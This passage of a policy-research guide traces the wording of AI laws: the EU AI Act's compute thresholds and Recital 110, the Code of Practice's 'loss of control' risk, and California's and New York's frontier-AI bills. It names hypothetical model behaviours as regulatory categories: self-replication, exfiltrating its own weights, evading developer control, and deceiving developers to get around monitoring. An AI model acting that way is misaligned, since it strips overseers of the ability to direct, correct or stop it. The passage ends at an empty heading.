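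The two meanings now overlap in practice. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) issued a warning about "systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models". A search for "systemic risk" and "AI models" will return that warning alongside documents on the AI Act, although the board oversees the financial system.

For the computation threshold, the October note credits researchers who had "identified proxies such as the amount of compute used for the training". It adds that the proxy came from very recent work on large language models alone, but does not name any publication.

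Kutterer identifies a likely source for the threshold, a July 2023 paper on regulating "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. The paper suggests, as one simple approach, treating any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation as potentially dangerous, and offers 10²⁶ operations as an example. The November draft uses the same figure. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is another possible source, since it used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting to the US government. The order came out between the October note, which had no number, and the November note, which did. The drafters could have taken the figure from the paper, the order or both, and the notes do not show which.

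The record is even thinner for 10²⁵, the number that became law. It matches neither the July paper's example nor the executive order's general threshold, and the text of 6 December introduces it without an explanatory note or recital.

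## Loss of control, from summit declarations to a recital and a code of practice

Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risk, and two of them concern AI that people may be unable to direct or stop. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a model pursues the goals people want it to. The other is models that copy themselves. The recital does not use the words "loss of control", but in July 2025 loss of control became one of four risks that companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess. The second half of the recital comes almost entirely from international declarations, so it is a good example for practising how to trace text that originates outside a legislature's own drafts.

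### Three meanings of "control"

EU product law is full of the word "control", and it rarely refers to AI escaping human direction. A researcher has to separate three ideas:

- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them in use, for example by overruling an output or pressing a stop button. A recruiter who rejects a hiring tool's ranking is exercising human oversight.
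- **A provider's control over its product.** This includes quality checks, tests of whether the product complies with the law, and protection of the model against theft.
- **Loss of control.** The AI system no longer does what people direct it to do, and they cannot correct or stop it.

A hiring tool that nobody supervises breaches Article 14, but anyone could still switch it off. If thieves copy a model, the provider has lost control of its product, although the model still follows the instructions of whoever runs it. A model with a careful provider and a stop button could be out of control if it bypassed the button.

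A search for "control" in the Act and its drafts mixes these ideas with several others:

| Passage | Where it is | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| "Market surveillance and control of AI systems" | Presidency note of 28 November 2023, Article 63 | Authorities check products |
| "based on internal control" | Annex on conformity assessment | A provider checks its own product |
| "border control management" | List of high-risk uses | States check who enters |
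| "capacity to control physical systems" | Recital 110 | An AI model operates machinery |
| "unintended issues of control" | Recital 110 | People fail to direct a model |

The two passages from Recital 110 are in the same sentence, but one is about a model's control over physical systems and the other is about people's control over the model. A model that operates a power station exactly as its owner wishes belongs in the fourth row, not the fifth.

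A search for the full phrase "loss of control" avoids these false hits but misses the idea when drafters used other words. The Parliament's mandate of June 2023 required foundation models to reach appropriate levels of corrigibility, which is close to the opposite of loss of control. A whole-word search for "control" would also miss Recital 27 of the Act, which describes AI that can be "appropriately controlled and overseen by humans".

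### Where the words of Recital 110 came from

The second half of the recital comes from three international texts of 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July. It lists five subjects the companies would cover when red-teaming their most powerful new models. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October, is a voluntary code that lists seven risks. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at a summit in England on 1 and 2 November.

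The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions substantial risks "from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with ...". The adopted recital, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 110*, contains the same 15 words. Neither of the other two texts has a matching phrase.

The recital's other seven risks come from the G7 code, in the same order:

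| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, 30 October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Adds nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors | Drops the non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a reminder that this can also help defenders | Adds the word "offensive" | Drops the reminder |
| Use of tools | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Keeps both |
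| Self-replication | Models that "make copies of themselves" | Adds "training other models" | Repeats the G7's 14 words |
| Bias | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of the law, including on privacy | Drops the breaches of the law |
| Democracy | Absent | Disinformation, loss of privacy, threats to democratic values | Keeps all of these, in another order |
| Chain reactions | Absent | One event with effects on "an entire city" or community | Repeats the G7's 31 words |

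Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared subjects, because two writers could independently decide to mention weapons or cyberattacks. The White House list refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code dropped a comma, leaving "design acquisition", and Recital 110 has the same error. Both the code and the recital also say "an entire domain activity", presumably meaning "an entire domain of activity". The EU's drafters are very unlikely to have made both mistakes independently.

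The G7 code is about "advanced AI systems", while the rules on systemic risk apply only to models, and the drafters removed the word "system" from four of the seven risks. "System interaction" became "interaction", and "advanced AI systems or models" became "models". In the item on cyberattacks, the edit produced an ungrammatical phrase. The G7 had written about "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". Someone seems to have cut "which systems can enable" and put "can be enabled" at the end, leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled", which the Official Journal published.

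A similar cut changed the meaning of the item on weapons. In the G7 code, barriers to entry may fall "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". With the mention of non-state actors removed, "including for" applies to weapons development instead, so weapons development becomes only one example of what might become easier.

The links between the American list and the G7 code are just as close. Their items on cyberattacks share 27 consecutive words, including the reminder about defenders. The White House also promised in the July document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", which is evidence of intention that shared wording alone cannot provide. So in less than five months, the idea that a model might copy itself passed from a list that American companies had accepted, through the G7, into a recital of an EU law. The G7 added the risk of models training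 other models.

A standard text-reuse program could easily miss the phrase from Bletchley. At roughly 105 characters, the phrase would score about 210 points, far below the 1,046-point threshold that Wilkerson and colleagues used for American bills.

The Bletchley Declaration describes frontier AI as models "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The AI Act also uses the words "match or exceed the capabilities" outside the recital, in its definition of high-impact capabilities. The shared phrase is only five ordinary words, but the timing supports a link. Between 17 October and 28 November, the drafters changed the test from surpassing the best models to matching them, and the summit took place in those weeks. If the drafters did borrow the phrase, the declaration had more effect on this definition, which helps decide which companies have duties,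 than on the better-known sentence about control.

### When the passage entered the draft

The G7 code and the declaration had been public for about four weeks when the Presidency sent the ambassadors its note of 28 November. The Council of the EU note does not contain the passage or anything similar. This is only weak evidence that the passage had not yet been written, because the note has hardly any recitals about models. It has two on the Digital Services Act, one on governance, a placeholder and the remark "other recitals to be developed". The drafters may have had the passage ready in another file.

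Article D of the note would have required providers of models with systemic risk to help the Commission with codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". A week later, the drafters had moved the phrase to the article on codes of practice, where it applies to the AI Office.

Among the Presidency's notes from autumn 2023 and the published compromise text, the earliest known text containing the passage is version 4, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023. The drafters could have added the passage up to five weeks earlier, since versions 2 and 3 are not public and the plain-text copy of version 4 has lost the bold type that marked new wording.

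Version 4 is closer to its source than the adopted text is. It refers to the need to "devote attention" to these risks, using the same verb as the G7 code. The Act changes this to "pay attention", so someone who compared only the final law with the code would miss the match. Version 4 also has a stray "such" in the phrase "international approaches such have so far identified". The sentence probably once continued "such as" and listed the documents by name. If an earlier version is found, it would be worth checking this line first.

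The EU institutions already had access to these texts. The Commission posted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023) on its website the day it was published. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), the presidents of the Commission and the European Council both take part in the G7 leaders' summit, and G7 ministers endorsed the whole Hiroshima package on 1 December 2023. The endorsement came five days before version 4 and may have reminded the drafters of the code. Spain, which held the Council presidency, was at Bletchley both as a country and as part of the EU. Either the Commission or the Council could therefore have supplied the wording.

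It is an open question whether any member of the Parliament had raised the risk before. An amendment from 2022 could have expressed the same idea as the late 2023 texts in different words. Members tabled thousands of amendments, and a search for "control" would return mostly references to border control and internal control. It would be better to search for "alignment", "replicate", "override" and "shut down", and then read every amendment to Article 14.

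The closest parallel so far is the corrigibility requirement in the Parliament's Article 28b, under which a developer had to keep its model correctable. It predates the declaration by four and a half months and was much stronger, because it was a duty in an article. The requirement disappeared during the negotiations and is in neither the December text nor the adopted Act. A borrowed sentence about paying attention to control went into a recital.

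### What the recital does in law

Suppose a provider tests whether its most advanced model can help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not whether it resists being shut down. The Commission could not fine the provider for breaching Recital 110. It would have to rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and argue that loss of control is a systemic risk of this model under the definition in Article 3.

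The recital would support that argument because it includes issues of control among its examples of systemic risk. But the risk must still meet the definition, and the provider could reply that its model lacks the abilities needed to pose it.

The provider might also argue that the EU's legislators were only reporting what others had found, since they wrote that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to issues of control, not that these issues are a systemic risk. I think this argument is weak, because the sentence opens with "In particular" and comes straight after a general account of systemic risks. A lawyer would still prefer a recital without the attribution.

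People who want the rules to focus on present-day failures quote the first half of the recital, which mentions major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. People worried about loss of control quote the second half, which contains the borrowed list.

The recital also had a practical effect that its drafters may not have foreseen. The Act leaves the details of assessing systemic risk to a code of practice, and the people who wrote that code needed a legal basis for each risk they included.

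### Loss of control in the drafts of the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which began in October 2024. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and a consultation had drawn nearly 430 submissions by the first draft. In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

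The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six systemic risks. One is "Loss of Control", which it defines, almost circularly, as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models".

The drafters had also split the recital's ideas among separate headings. Self-replication and the "ability to train other models" became dangerous capabilities, or things a model can do. Misalignment with human intent became a dangerous propensity, or something a model tends to do. Human oversight was on a list of circumstances that can affect the risk, and the use of models to automate AI research was a separate systemic risk. The item on weapons again has the comma between "design" and "acquisition", so somebody had either noticed the mistake or gone back to an older source.

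The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the risk "Loss of human oversight", although its definition still refers to an inability to "oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI. The new name resembled the wording of Article 14, so a reader could easily have taken it for the ordinary supervision of high-risk systems. Anyone who searched the second draft for "loss of control" could have wrongly concluded that the drafters had deleted the risk.

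The third draft, from March 2025, reorganised the whole document. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 18 commitments, 16 of them only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it drops the performance indicators of the earlier drafts. The final text followed in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, went back to the original name and wrote a much fuller definition:

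| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Loss of Control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| What people lose | Control | Oversight and control | The ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Which AI | "Powerful autonomous" models | "Powerful autonomous" AI | Any model with systemic risk |
| Harm mentioned | None | Threats to public safety, or other systemic risks | None |
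| Automated AI research | A separate risk | Part of this risk | One possible cause of this risk |

The final definition replaces an abstract noun with three abilities that an evaluator could test separately. If a company could still shut a model down but further training no longer changed its behaviour, the final definition would count this as a loss of control, because people could not reliably modify the model. It would have been arguable whether the first draft covered this case.

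The definition then lists possible causes, some of which adapt wording from Recital 110. "Alignment with human intent" became "misalignment with human intent or values", "self-replicating" became "self-replication", and "training other models" became "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The other causes, such as deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, have no counterpart in the recital. Most of them had already appeared in the first draft's lists of capabilities and propensities.

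**What signatories have to do.** For most risks, a signatory first compiles a list of candidates, then analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. Loss of control skips these steps. It is one of four "specified" risks that every signatory must treat as identified, along with help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The signatory must then:

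- write scenarios of how the risk could materialise
- gather evidence, including by testing the model
- estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable
- if it is not, add safeguards and assess the risk again

A company that thinks loss of control is far-fetched may conclude that the risk from its model is acceptable, but it cannot leave the risk out. It has to complete the process before it puts the model on the market and report the results to the AI Office.

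The final Code also connects loss of control with protecting a model against theft. Its glossary defines the exfiltration of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as their removal from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Security measures against theft are therefore also measures against a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. A search for "control" still finds unrelated uses, however, such as the statistical phrase "controlling for confounding variables" in the same glossary.

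Samwald and colleagues justify the four specified risks by reference to "international approaches" under Article 56 and Recital 110. In the second draft, one criterion for including a risk was recognition by major international frameworks, with the Hiroshima code as the first example. For self-replication, the recital and the Hiroshima code amount to a single endorsement, because the recital's drafters copied that item from the code. Anyone counting how many authorities recognise a risk should first check which of them copied from the others.

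### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came during the consultation on the first draft. In *EU AI Act*, published on 12 December 2024, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". A threat model is an account of how the harm would come about.

The complaint about the definition was fair when it was made, because the draft's definition was a single circular line. The final text addresses most of the complaint by naming three abilities, listing causes, and requiring each signatory to write its own scenarios. The company that built the model therefore has to explain how harm would occur, which is unlikely to satisfy a critic who wanted independent researchers to do so.

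The final Code's preamble responds in general terms to the objection that the risk is "speculative". It invokes the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data" does not yet allow a full assessment, and calls on signatories to take the current direction of research into account. On this view, limited evidence is a reason to keep investigating. However, almost any imaginable harm could qualify. The second draft had guarded against this by including two further considerations, whether a provider can assess the risk and whether anyone has shown that it can be done. Hugging Face was also judging the evidence of late 2024, so calling the risk speculative two years later requires new support.

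Hugging Face's other main objection was that the list's categories came from the safety policies of a few large developers, and that smaller companies and outsiders had less chance to shape them. The drafting record partly supports this. The items on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication go back to a list that American AI companies accepted in July 2023. But the phrase about control comes from a declaration by governments, and the EU's legislators had adopted it before work on the Code began. A code that left out loss of control would have omitted an example in the recital it was supposed to apply. Hugging Face cited that recital, Recital 110, for major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but did not mention that it also includes issues of control.

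One of its points does seem to have had an effect. It wrote that automated AI research "is not in itself a risk" and could at best contribute to other risks. A week later, the second draft no longer listed automated AI research separately, and the drafters explained that they had clarified "that model capabilities are not risks in themselves". They did not credit anyone for the change, and with hundreds of participants, someone else may well have made the same comment.

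Hugging Face had described large-scale discrimination as one of the better-founded categories, but the final Code gave it less weight than the earlier drafts had. Discrimination was on the compulsory list in both 2024 drafts. In the final Code, it is only an example that signatories should draw on when looking for further risks.

The AI Office raised a different difficulty in a box in the second draft. Because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, it said the list of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in guidelines from the Office. The final Code kept the list, so a company that has not signed can argue that nothing obliges it to treat loss of control as a fixed item. The Commission seems to disagree. Its July 2025 press release, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives "risks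 related to loss of control over the model" as an example of systemic risk and adds that the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate such risks. The press release is not a source of law, but it suggests how the Commission, which enforces the Act, reads Recital 110.

Some researchers who take the risk seriously also criticize the Code's definition. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor California's law on frontier AI defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. For AI that a company uses internally, the paper defines it as people no longer being able to reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" what the AI does. The Code's definition does not include auditing or reversing. If a company can switch off an AI agent at any moment but cannot reconstruct or undo the changes the agent made to its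 servers, it has lost control under the 2026 definition. Whether this counts as loss of control under the Code is doubtful, because people can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, makes a similar complaint about policy in general. It argues that decision-makers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means, although the term now appears in legislation, the Code and companies' safety policies.

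### The Code in late 2026

The Code is voluntary, and it matters mainly because it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) told providers that they could rely on the Safety and Security chapter for their duties on systemic risk, but the Code's objectives state that signing does not prove compliance. In the summer of 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

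The Code's wording has spread into companies' own documents. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published a month after the Code, uses the Code's four specified risks as its "primary risk categories". A company policy from before July 2025 that mentions loss of control may be a source of the Code's wording, but a later one is more likely to be a copy. For researchers tracing the wording, a policy's date therefore matters more than its similarity to the Code.

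Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A decision that faults a provider's assessment of loss of control would be the first clear case of an authority applying the concept. The decision's reasoning would also show how much weight the Commission gives to a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration.

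## The same method applied to California and New York

California publishes every amended version of a bill, so the method can be tested there with no drafts missing. Two bills by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, overlap substantially with the EU's rules on systemic risk. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against "critical harm". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) borrowed from both bills.

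### What California publishes for each bill

Whenever either house amends a bill, the California Legislature issues a new version with additions in italics and deletions struck through. The first page lists the dates of all earlier amendments. SB 1047 has 12 versions: the text introduced on 7 February 2024, five amended in the Senate, five amended in the Assembly, and the enrolled text, which is the final version sent to the governor.

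The markings show only the changes since the previous version, so a definition that changed two versions ago looks unchanged. They also disappear in plain text, as they do in Council documents. In a plain-text copy of the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill would "require authorize" developers to assess their models before training. The drafters had replaced "require" with "authorize", which made the assessment optional.

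Committee staff write an analysis of the bill before each hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is 38 pages long and lists three co-sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It also lists the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents.

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposed the bill or campaigns for it. Most other American sources call the legislator the sponsor, as the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* does with Wiener and SB 1047. California Senate floor analyses list outside sponsors under the heading "SOURCE". The California Legislature's *SB 53* lists Economic Security California Action, Encode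 and the Secure AI Project this way, so a search for "sponsor" could miss them.

The analyses sometimes explain drafting mistakes that an EU researcher would have to infer. In a footnote, the California Senate Judiciary Committee states that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition of a covered model by accident and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. They no longer appear in that paragraph in the 16 April version.

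The Legislature also publishes every vote. The Assembly passed SB 1047 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) says that the Chief Clerk keeps all amendments the Assembly considered that day and provides them on request. Governors publish their reasons for a veto, and sometimes for a signature.

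Tracking sites are less reliable on a bill's status. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* labels the bill "Active" just above the date of its veto, and LegiPlex's last entry lists consideration of the veto as pending. The session ended in 2024 without an override, so the bill did not become law.

### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it, already contained the term "critical harm", but only as a cross-reference to a list under another term, "hazardous capability". A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of four harms, and if the harm would be much harder to cause without such a model:

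- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats of comparable severity

The bill had a dollar threshold but did not define "mass casualties", so it set no minimum number of deaths. Its threshold for training computation was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the AI Act.

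The list of harms did not change during the spring, while the drafters rewrote the duties around it. The first substantial edits to the list are in the California Legislature's version of 5 June. The third item now referred to a human "with the necessary mental state", and the conduct had to cause bodily harm, theft of property or harm to property. The mental-state wording addressed the objection that most serious crimes require intent, which a court might doubt that software has. By the same date, the fourth item covered only "grave" threats, and the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

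One of the June edits made the definitions circular. A developer could claim an exemption from most duties if it had reasonable assurance that its model lacked a hazardous capability. The new wording defined a hazardous capability by comparison with a model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so each term depended on the other.

The problem lasted about two weeks. On 18 June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed to remove the exemption and attach the list of harms directly to "critical harm". The committee also added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million damage threshold in the items on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. Under the earlier text, an attack that killed hundreds of people by cutting off power to hospitals, but did just $100 million of damage, could have qualified only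 under the catch-all.

The heading of the committee analysis gives the 5 June version of the bill "as proposed to be amended", so its summary does not match the bill then in print. The next version came out on 20 June. The earliest record of the free-standing definition is therefore the committee analysis, two days before a version of the bill could have contained it.

Staff described the amendments in the synopsis as clarifying and strengthening the bill, which does not explain why deaths became an alternative to monetary damage. Their more general reason is clearer, since the synopsis opens with a letter by current and former employees of AI companies and twice quotes its warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Those words are not in the bill's definition of critical harm. A search for "loss of control" would therefore find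 the analysis, which uses the concept to justify the bill, but miss the provisions that staff thought would address it.

SB 1047 expressed the idea in other ways. The findings in every version included a warning about AI "not properly subject to human controls". The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to report safety incidents, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights.

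Wiener announced further amendments on 15 August, and the Legislature published the next version on 19 August. One of the bill's co-sponsors summarised the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The summary also covers two changes to the definition: a model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere no longer counted.

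The California Legislature changed the item on autonomous conduct again in the enrolled text. In that version, the model "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the conduct would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The new phrase describes how much people oversee the model, which is easier to prove than autonomy.

The range of crimes had also widened. The committee's June proposal covered only serious or violent felonies, a category that in California generally excludes fraud. If a model had defrauded investors of $600 million without supervision, the June wording would probably not have applied, but the final wording would. So amendments that people remember as concessions to industry also left one part of the definition broader than it had been in June. The change came between the 20 June and 22 August versions, and the marked-up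 copies from that interval would show the date.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's scope. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about foundation models the year before. The next bill had a new definition of severe harm, which Newsom's objection did not require.

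### "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the proposal date given in *California SB 53*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The bill's rules on catastrophic risk should not be dated from then, because the duty to publish safety protocols was added in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The caption in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* is "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", where CalCompute is a plan for a public computing cluster. A definition of severe risk could still be older than July, since a rule that protects whistleblowers has to state which dangers they may report, so researchers should look for one in the spring versions.

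The event in between was a report. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. (The Center's sister organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047.)

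The July staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented amendments that the committee had drawn from the group's report, including a duty to disclose when a model exceeds a capability threshold. The committee also limited the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The analysis gives the change, its source and the reason for it in one place, which Council compromise texts seldom do.

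The last large rewrite is dated 5 September 2025. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the rewrite merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

The Act as signed, now in California's Business and Professions Code, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

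| Element | SB 1047 as introduced, 7 February 2024 | Changes up to the enrolled text, 3 September 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | "Hazardous capability" | "Critical harm" on its own, from the 18 June proposal | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Deaths | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | Also for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, from 18 June | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
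| Damage | $500 million | Same figure | More than $1 billion |
| Weapons | Creation or use | None | Expert-level assistance |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | By a model that carries out the attack or gives "precise instructions" | On any target, if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Conduct that would be a crime | Any breach of the Penal Code | Mental state added 5 June; serious or violent felonies in the 18 June proposal; intent, recklessness or gross negligence by the end | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
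| Catch-all | Comparable threats | "Grave" by 5 June | None |
| Evading control | None | None | Present by 5 September 2025 |

The table shows that SB 53 made the definition more precise but dropped some cases, which a count of edits would miss. SB 53 replaces SB 1047's "mass casualties" with a number, so a company can tell in advance what counts. But if a criminal used a model's step-by-step instructions to attack a power grid personally, SB 1047 would have covered the result. SB 53 appears not to, because it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

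The clause on evading control has no counterpart in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. It may be older than 5 September, since it is phrased like an item from the list of dangerous capabilities that the drafters merged into the definition that day. Evading control counts only as a way for a catastrophe to happen, so a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would not meet the definition unless there was a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

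The Act also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its definition of "critical safety incident", the category of events that developers must report to the state. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This condition is consistent with the September analysis, which lists a reduction of "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that merely increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 still covers some near misses in a separate category, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

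California put the phrase into an operative article, while the EU's legislators left the idea in a recital. However, the Californian duty is to report what has already gone wrong, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for signatories to assess the risk before release.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act as its sponsors. New York marks each amended version of a bill with a letter, so S6953B, the text lawmakers passed in June 2025, is the second amended version of Senate bill 6953.

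That text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from either a weapon or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". In the second case, the conduct had to be a crime that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". SB 1047's enrolled text has the same words, and in both bills the same clause on solicitation and aiding and abetting follows. The New York drafters almost certainly worked from the vetoed California bill. SB 53's phrase, "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", seems to combine the two, but the words are too common to show who borrowed from whom.

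New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that the Legislature passes a second one to change it, a practice known as chapter amendments. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, that the talks seemed to reach a stalemate, and that legislative leaders strengthened her text before she signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text.

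The penalties were a compromise between the legislature and the governor. The June bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, and they settled on $1 million and $3 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

It is easy to get the text of this law wrong for the period after the signature. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* states that Hochul "signed a revised version", but what she signed was the June bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. They came in a second bill, with the numbers A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate:

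| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the June text |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces S8828 |
| 28 January | The Senate passes it by 58 votes to 1 |
| 11 March | The Assembly passes it |
| 27 March | Hochul signs it as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended Act takes effect |

The dates for S8828 come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). For more than three months, New York's enacted law contained a definition of critical harm that its governor and legislators had already agreed to rewrite.

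The amendments brought in much of California's wording. The June bill had required reports of "safety incidents", while the agreed version uses California's term, "critical safety incidents". It also covers companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on computation. But New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. New York had now taken wording from California twice, first from a failed bill and then from the law that succeeded it.

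### Current status and federal law

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act has passed but does not yet apply. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* treated both as current law, along with a newer one in Illinois.

Congress could displace all three. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as applying to laws "targeting the development of AI models", which fairly describes SB 53. The draft would also make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, so the concept might survive in federal law even if the state definitions did not. In September, *Senate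 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Both were drafts when they were reported, and drafts do not displace state law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the executive order President Trump issued shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order does not displace those laws either, and they remain law unless a court or Congress overrides them.

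### How the three records compare

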